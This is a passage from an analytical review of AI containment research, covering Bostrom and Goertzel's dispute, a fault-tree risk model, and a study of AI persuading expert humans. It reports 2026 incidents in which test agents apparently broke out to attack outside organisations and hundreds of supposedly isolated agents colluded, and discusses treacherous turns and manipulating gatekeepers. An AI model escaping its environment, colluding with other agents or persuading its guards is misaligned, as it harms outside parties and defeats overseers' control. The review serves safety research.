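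The reviewers also wanted the controls to be "unified", but did not consider the possible drawbacks. If developers unify the layers by building them on the same code, the layers could all share a flaw, as Drexler's specialists might. Developers could avoid this by letting the layers share warnings while keeping enforcement separate, but then someone has to make sure the shared warnings do not become a weakness. The review does not offer a design that would settle how much to connect the layers.

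Pittman and colleagues argued mostly by analogy. They discussed attacks on voice assistants and image classifiers, and a program that automates security testing, to suggest what malicious AI might be like. They also discussed generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and another judges whether each is real. The two improve by competing until they reach an equilibrium. Pittman and colleagues thought that a container keeps an AGI out of equilibrium with its surroundings, and that the AGI might defeat the container by restoring the equilibrium, whether by accident or on purpose.

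For the two networks, equilibrium is the point at which the judge gives every image a 0.5 probability of being real. The reviewers do not say what the corresponding quantity would be in a container, so it is hard to tell what would count as evidence for their claim. They also see these networks as a possible model for using a narrow AI to guard an AGI. But a guard trained to that equilibrium would be useless, because its verdicts would be no better than chance.

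The review's stronger point, which it shares with the *Guidelines*, is that the difficulties lie partly in how the pieces interact. Babcock and his co-authors described how their layers should fit together, but they had not shown that real ones did, which would require building a container.

### Whether anyone built the container

Babcock and colleagues called for a prototype but did not report building one. They advised developers to adapt and combine existing tools for isolating programs, since they thought it premature to write a new one from scratch. None of these tools had been designed for AGI, and Babcock and colleagues did not expect any of them alone to hold a greater-than-human intelligence. The prototype had to run common machine learning software on many connected computers and on graphics processors, which existing tools did not readily allow. They wanted its builders to publish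 the code and send early versions to AI researchers for criticism.

Some of what they called light containment, such as firewalls and software for isolating programs, was already in everyday use. But no container yet existed that combined such parts and had survived years of expert review. *Detecting Synthetic Phenomenology in a Contained Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) states that there were still no practical containment solutions, and that no branch of cybersecurity could provide one.

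The 2020 paper, which is about how to test whether an AGI has conscious experience, also identifies a drawback of containment that the *Guidelines* does not discuss. It argues that a container puts a barrier between the AGI and the instruments used to test it. Developers would also have to decide in advance what the AGI should not know, which could affect how it answers questions about its experience. Containment may interfere with other tests too. A container is supposed to make testing possible, but the more tightly it restricts what goes in and out, the fewer tests developers can run.

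Later researchers, like Babcock and his co-authors, gave containment a modest role. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) cites the *Guidelines* and describes confinement as a foundation for testing and for developing further safety properties, but not as an ideal long-term solution.

*Guillotine* (2025) proposes a system that is closer to a complete container, built around a hypervisor, which is software that runs other software in isolation and controls its access to the machine. The paper argues that known techniques are not enough for AIs that could threaten humanity, so engineers should design the hypervisor together with the processors, memory, storage and network equipment beneath it. They would also add physical fail-safes like those in nuclear power plants and aircraft. This is more ambitious than adapting existing tools and would be harder to adopt, because developers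 would have to replace their hardware as well as their software.

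## The points on which the critics divide, and the evidence

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy wanted to contain an AI to make it safer to develop. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who worked on the open-source AGI project OpenCog, thought an AI was less likely to go wrong if it dealt with many people as it developed. If he is right, a stricter box could make an AI more dangerous. The critics also disagreed about whether containment matters before anyone builds a superintelligence, whether the danger comes from one system or many, and whether developers can trust the people who guard a box.

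### Goertzel's reply to Bostrom

*Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (Goertzel, 2015), a long review, answers the book's wider claims and does not go through the control methods in chapter 9. Goertzel agreed with Bostrom that superintelligence was possible, would probably follow human-level AI within years rather than decades, and would be very hard to predict. He also expected a self-improving AI to drop the goals its makers gave it. But he did not think superintelligence was likely to kill everyone, and he complained that Bostrom kept moving from "possible" to "likely" without much argument.

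Bostrom had argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any goal. Goertzel replied that this has little bearing on the AIs people will actually build. He argued that developers will teach an AI and work with it, rather than pick a mind at random from all the possible ones, and that its values will grow out of that experience. He later turned this into two theses in *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*. The first is that an AI that people teach interactively as it approaches human intelligence will probably adopt their values genuinely. The second is that an AI that starts with such values and then modifies itself will end up roughly where humans would if they gradually made themselves more intelligent.

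In an essay version for the IEET, Goertzel wrote that an argument by Loosemore had started him thinking. As he understood it, the argument was that an AI with human values would want to keep them as it became more intelligent, partly because those values include a desire for advanced AIs to keep them. Goertzel did not fully follow Loosemore's reasoning and looked for a similar claim that he found easier to justify. Loosemore's version works only if the AI has already learned the right values, because an AI that had learned them slightly wrong might preserve the mistakes just as carefully.

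Goertzel accepted that nobody can rule out a treacherous turn, but he saw no reason to think it especially likely. He suggested studying AIs well below the human level to find out when they turn on their makers, and whether a closer relationship with their makers makes this less common.

Goertzel's sharpest criticism was of secrecy. Late in the book, Bostrom imagines an international project to build a safe superintelligence, and says its scientists might have to live in isolation and communicate with the world through one vetted channel. Goertzel called this outlook "vanguardism", the belief that only a small elite can be trusted with the work. He preferred open development, in which people all over the world could contribute technical and moral insight. He admitted that hostile groups could copy the code, but suspected that they would progress more slowly than everyone else.

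Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, had been more even-handed. They preferred openness but thought neither openness nor secrecy was a complete solution, and they could not weigh the risks rigorously because nobody understood how open knowledge of dangerous technologies spreads. They noted that secrecy can also fail, since a member of an elite group may defect or outsiders may seize control of it. They also wanted the early stages of an AI's self-improvement to go fairly slowly, with a great deal of human involvement. Boxing could help slow those stages but hinder human involvement.

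### Putting numbers on the disagreement

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, tried to work out how much the dispute between Bostrom and Goertzel matters. They used a fault tree, a method from engineering that starts with a disaster and works back to the failures that would have to happen first. In their tree, a superintelligence causes a global catastrophe only if all six of these things are true:

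1. An AI that can improve itself until it becomes superintelligent is possible.
2. Somebody builds one, and it does improve itself.
3. Containment fails, so the AI gains a decisive strategic advantage.
4. People fail to give the AI safe goals.
5. The AI fails to give itself safe goals.
6. No other agent, such as another AI, deters it from acting on them.

The paper uses "containment" more broadly than is usual in the debate, for anything that keeps an AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, including other AIs that hold it back. It uses "confinement" for boxing.

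The probability of catastrophe is the product of the six probabilities. Baum and colleagues set the first, second and sixth to 1 for convenience, because the dispute does not concern those three. The result therefore depends only on the third, fourth and fifth.

The third point depends partly on whether people can recognise an AI's bad values in time. Bostrom's concept of the treacherous turn suggests that they may not. Goertzel had argued that lies quickly become complicated, so an AI less intelligent than its overseers would probably give itself away by doing something people disliked before it knew that they disliked it or had learned to pretend. Baum and colleagues named this the "sordid stumble".

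The fourth point is how hard it would be to give an AI human values. Bostrom thought it very hard. Goertzel thought it was harder than teaching an AI most other things, but not extraordinarily hard, since AIs were getting better at learning complicated material. Baum and colleagues argued that acceptable values may be easier for an AI to acquire than the ability to take over the world, because nearly every person has such values and almost nobody has that ability. They conceded that an AI's mind could differ too much from a human one for the comparison to hold.

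The fifth point is whether an AI that starts with bad goals would keep them. Bostrom expected it to protect them, because it could achieve them only if it kept wanting to. Goertzel suggested that nearly all superintelligent minds might converge on the same values, such as joy, growth and choice. Values that abstract could be compatible with much that humans find abhorrent, so he did not promise that people would like the result.

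Neither man had given probabilities, so Baum and colleagues chose figures to represent each man's position. They then assigned a weight to each position, assuming that one of the two men was right about each question.

| What has to go wrong | Probability on Bostrom's view | Probability on Goertzel's view | Weight on Bostrom | Weight on Goertzel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
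| People fail to give the AI safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| The AI fails to give itself safe goals | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The first row differs by only 0.1 because containment depends on the speed of takeoff as well as on spotting bad values. The weights reflect Baum and colleagues' own opinions. They favoured Goertzel on the first question because AIs in 2017 could recognise faces but were far from able to outwit people with lies. They favoured Bostrom on the third because they saw no reason for all AIs to converge on one set of values.

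Each row gives a weighted average. For containment it is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.51. The other two rows average 0.55 and 0.905. Multiplying the three averages gives about a 25% chance of catastrophe. Bostrom's figures alone give 51%, Goertzel's alone give 10%, and weighting the two men equally gives 26%.

Baum and colleagues had little confidence in these numbers, which they had produced with little effort, mainly for illustration. They thought 25% was probably too high, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, partly because they had treated the creation of a self-improving AI as certain. If its probability were 0.1, for example, the estimate would fall to 2.5%. Even so, they noted that a 10% chance of catastrophe would be alarming, so on these figures even Goertzel's optimistic view would justify serious precautions.

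### Whether stronger confinement lowers the risk

The model is more useful for showing how confinement might affect different risks. A stronger box should be less likely to fail. But Baum and colleagues pointed out that it could also keep an AI from learning what people value, much as a program cannot learn to recognise faces if it sees very few of them. Strengthening the box would then reduce one risk and raise the other, and how strong to make it would depend on which risk changed more.

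The case for heavy containment depends on the first effect being larger than the second, and Goertzel's argument depends on the opposite. Bostrom's claim that physical containment was unlikely to cause a catastrophe that would not have happened anyway also depends on an assumption, that a box does little harm to an AI's values.

Baum and colleagues did not estimate either effect of a strict box, so the example below combines their starting figures with two invented effects. In the example, the box reduces the chance of containment failure by a third and raises the chance of unsafe goals halfway from its starting value to 100%.

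| View | Containment fails, without and with the strict box | People fail to give safe goals, without and with the strict box | Risk of catastrophe, without and with the strict box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's figures | 0.6, then 0.4 | 0.9, then 0.95 | 51%, then 36% |
| Goertzel's figures | 0.5, then 0.33 | 0.4, then 0.7 | 10%, then 12% |
| Weighted average | 0.51, then 0.34 | 0.55, then 0.775 | 25%, then 24% |

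The same box makes the world safer if Bostrom is right and slightly more dangerous if Goertzel is. On Bostrom's figures, there is already a 90% chance that people will fail to give the AI safe goals, so confinement can raise that chance by at most ten percentage points. Any box that reduced the chance of containment failure by more than a tenth would be worth having, however badly it affected the AI's education. On Goertzel's figures, the AI will probably turn out well if people teach it, so cutting it off from them could do real damage.

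The case for a strict box therefore depends on how well the work on values is going, which is awkward for developers who want to use the box while they do that work. Baum and colleagues suggested reducing the conflict by putting a large collection of human decisions and ethical reflections inside the box. Babcock and his co-authors had a similar hope but worried that the same information might help an AI manipulate people.

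The model also leaves out the main benefit Babcock and his co-authors expected from containment, which was a safe place to find and correct an AI's faults. Using a box this way might lower the fourth probability instead of raising it. Yampolskiy co-wrote both papers, so the omission is surprising.

Baum and colleagues were wrong to treat Bostrom as a clear supporter of strong confinement. They cite his passage about isolating the scientists, but that passage is about controlling a project and protecting its secrets, not about how tightly to box the AI. In chapter 9, Bostrom treats physical containment as a useful extra. Goertzel's objection to secrecy is therefore mostly separate from the dispute over confinement, since an open project could still run its AI in a strict box.

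The sordid stumble also does not cover every kind of treacherous turn. Goertzel acknowledged that Bostrom considered another kind, in which an AI becomes clever enough to find a new and nastier way of achieving its goals. Such an AI might behave well at first because ordinary helpfulness is the best method it knows, so its overseers would have no deception to detect.

Researchers could narrow the disagreement by training copies of the same system with different amounts of human contact and comparing how they behave in unfamiliar situations. If the isolated copies behaved no worse, Goertzel's worry would have less support. Researchers would still need to distinguish systems with good values from those that only act as if they had them, and any deception they failed to detect would be missing from the results.

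### Whether containment matters before superintelligence

Critics disagreed about whether containment is a problem only for very advanced machines. Some were content to wait because they expected superintelligence to be decades away, and that position holds only if less advanced machines do not need containment. The case for light and medium containment depends on the opposite view, that such machines do need it, as does Arnold and Scheutz's argument that ordinary systems can do serious harm. Bostrom could accept either view. He recommended several of his methods for use during development, although he was mainly concerned with what would happen afterwards.

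Events in 2026 have largely settled this. OpenAI acknowledged in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that agents it was testing had probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). These systems were highly capable with computers but were not superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, which requires greatly exceeding people in virtually every domain.

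The July case also supports one of the less obvious arguments for a container. Babcock and his co-authors wanted it to protect the tests as well as the outside world. In August 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test was scored. An AI can therefore have a reason to leave its test environment even if it has no plan for world domination and no wish to be free.

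The incidents are also evidence about the sordid stumble. Systems that were not yet superintelligent did things their makers did not want, and people found out, as Goertzel would have predicted. But Baum and colleagues had expected such behaviour to appear early enough to give people plenty of time to contain it. In July, people recognised the problem only after it had affected somebody else, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

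This evidence gives neither side much support for its claims about more advanced systems. An AI that had successfully hidden its aims would not appear in the record of known incidents, so the record cannot show that treacherous turns are rare. It cannot show that they are common either, because an agent that breaks a rule to do well in a test has not necessarily been hiding its aims until it could act on them.

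The incidents are also better evidence of how companies ran their tests than of what a container could achieve, because a better container might have held the same systems. Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, and nobody has shown that any of the environments had gone through the years of independent review that Babcock and his co-authors recommended.

Nobody should trust a container with a strong system if it has failed to hold a weaker one with the same aims, but even if it holds the weaker system, the stronger one may still find a way out. If a container passes 1,000 independent tests, its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% level of confidence, and that figure applies only to systems like those in the tests. A superintelligence would be a different kind of system, and Bostrom argues that it might notice something nobody had thought to test.

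Developers could learn more by testing one container against a series of increasingly capable systems. If failures rose steadily with ability, developers would have some warning of where the container would stop being adequate. If the container held for a long time and then failed abruptly, the earlier results would have been misleading. Researchers cannot know in advance which pattern they will find, and the most capable systems are also the most dangerous to test.

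### Whether the problem is one system or many

Bostrom's most alarming scenario requires one project to get so far ahead that nobody can stop its AI. Hanson's argument depends on power staying spread among many parties, and Drexler's depends on separate systems checking one another without conspiring. Goertzel also thought that open development would probably produce several AGIs in different places, and guessed that this would be safer than a single project, though he called the point debatable. The balance between these AGIs would disappear if they fused into some kind of combined mind, which he said might happen.

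METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the attack in July, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a less severe case that researchers discovered later. They found 18,000 posts by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had used the public internet to communicate while retrieving information from the web. The agents' claim to be OpenAI's is not proof, but the case suggests that the July communication was not unique.

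A developer may now run hundreds of agents at once, and has to control what passes between them as well as what passes between them and the outside world. This makes the picture of a single AI alone in its box hard to defend. Pittman and Soboleski were right to allow for groups of AGIs in their vocabulary, though their scheme included little else about how such groups would behave.

These cases support Hanson's view less than one might expect from the number of agents. He expected safety to come from competing parties with different interests and shared laws. The July agents all came from one company and were taking part in the same evaluation, so the 700 of them were not independent powers. They are closer to the AI copies Bostrom worried about in chapter 11, which cooperate so well that they act almost as one.

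METR's findings somewhat weaken the case for Drexler's plan. He thought developers could easily keep sufficiently different AIs from colluding. The findings do not test his full plan, but they show that calling agents separate does not stop them from working together. About 500 of the agents stayed out of the attack, but Drexler needs an AI that also notices what the others are doing and tells a human.

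Researchers could test this directly by having some agents monitor others, varying how similar the monitors were to the agents they watched, and recording how often the monitors reported a violation. If AIs from different developers reliably reported one another but copies of the same AI did not, Drexler's emphasis on diversity would look sound. If neither did, a developer would gain little by adding more AIs as guards.

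No experiment of this kind would settle the larger question between Bostrom and Hanson, which is how quickly a leading project could pull ahead once AIs did most of its research. A lead that kept growing by itself would support Bostrom, and one that rivals kept closing would support Hanson. The Baum model does not address the question. It assumes that no other agent will deter a dangerous AI, which its creators thought was close to the truth. An even chance of deterrence would halve their 25% estimate.

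### Whether people can guard a box

Bostrom doubted that people could reliably guard a boxed AI that was still useful. The case for boxing assumes that people can be reliable enough, at least when they are trained and the AI's communication channel is narrow. Yudkowsky played a boxed AI in informal role-plays, but these involved no real AI and very low stakes, so they cannot show how professional gatekeepers would do against a machine.

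In June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere first released a study comparing AIs with expert human persuaders, which provides much better evidence about persuasion. The revised version, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in four experiments. It mentions that an AI with the wrong objectives might use persuasion to influence the people auditing it, but it is not about containment and does not discuss Bostrom's chapter.

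In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a typed conversation with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, without being told which, and rated the position again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

To give the humans a good chance, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 ordinary people, along with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They let the debaters choose the topics and paid them to prepare. The top performers in these groups won prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers later added professional canvassers from a fundraising firm.

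| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion, compared with the control group | How much further the AIs moved it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people chosen at random | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

No individual did better than the AIs' average. Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. They improved only slightly and still lost.

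Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who spoke to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who spoke to humans, depending on the group. This result is particularly relevant to a gatekeeper, who begins by opposing the AI's release.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and asked, after the conversation, how much of it they wanted to give to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence, although the canvassers' firm had spent seven years raising money for that charity.

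These results make it harder to argue that people are naturally resistant to machines. But a gatekeeper's situation differs from the participants' in ways that could matter a great deal. Nobody had warned the participants, trained them or given them anything to protect. They had no colleagues to consult and no reason to refuse. They risked nothing by changing their minds about a policy and lost little by giving away part of a small bonus, whereas a gatekeeper who released an AI could lose their job or suffer much worse. An average shift of 13 points on an opinion scale does not show how likely a gatekeeper is to break the rules.

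Some of these differences may protect gatekeepers less than they seem to. Gatekeepers would know they were talking to an AI, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Gatekeepers would also be experts, but participants who knew more about an issue were only a little less susceptible to the AI's advantage. A gatekeeper might also talk to the same system every day for months, while participants in the study had single conversations of a few minutes.

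Slowing an AI down made it less persuasive, which is the study's best news for supporters of boxing. The AIs normally replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took around a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues tested a version that had to write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and across all the groups, those who made more claims were more persuasive.

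This supports limiting what a boxed AI can say. Bostrom thought a narrower channel would lower the risk of manipulation without removing it, and that is what happened here. The restricted AI was still as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters after they had been coached, and those debaters moved opinion by nearly ten points. The same limit might not work on a better persuader. These AIs seem to have won by supplying more information, but a superintelligence might need far fewer words because it could choose the one argument most likely to affect a particular person.

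The participants were also poor judges of accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones. This is a problem for any plan that relies on people to keep an AI honest by judging its answers, including Bostrom's reward tokens and the scheme for buying the truth from an untrustworthy adviser. Both need someone who can check the evidence, and most people apparently can't do that during a quick conversation.

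The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, between five and ten months after the political conversations. The AIs' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. If persuasion usually fades, a project might protect itself by making staff wait before acting on any request to loosen the controls. But Hackenburg and colleagues did not measure how quickly the effect faded in the first days or weeks, and an AI that could keep talking during the waiting period might renew it.

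A direct test would use trained staff who knew what they were guarding and stood to lose something by giving in. Researchers could randomly assign each one to an AI or a skilled human persuader, vary how much the persuader could write, and count how often the guards broke a rule. They could also test whether requiring a second person's approval helped, or whether an argument that worked on one guard usually worked on the other. If current AIs often succeeded, that would be a strong reason not to rely on human guards against a superintelligence. If they always failed, developers would have learned how to guard the AIs they already have, but a superintelligence might still be persuasive in ways that no existing AI or human persuader is.
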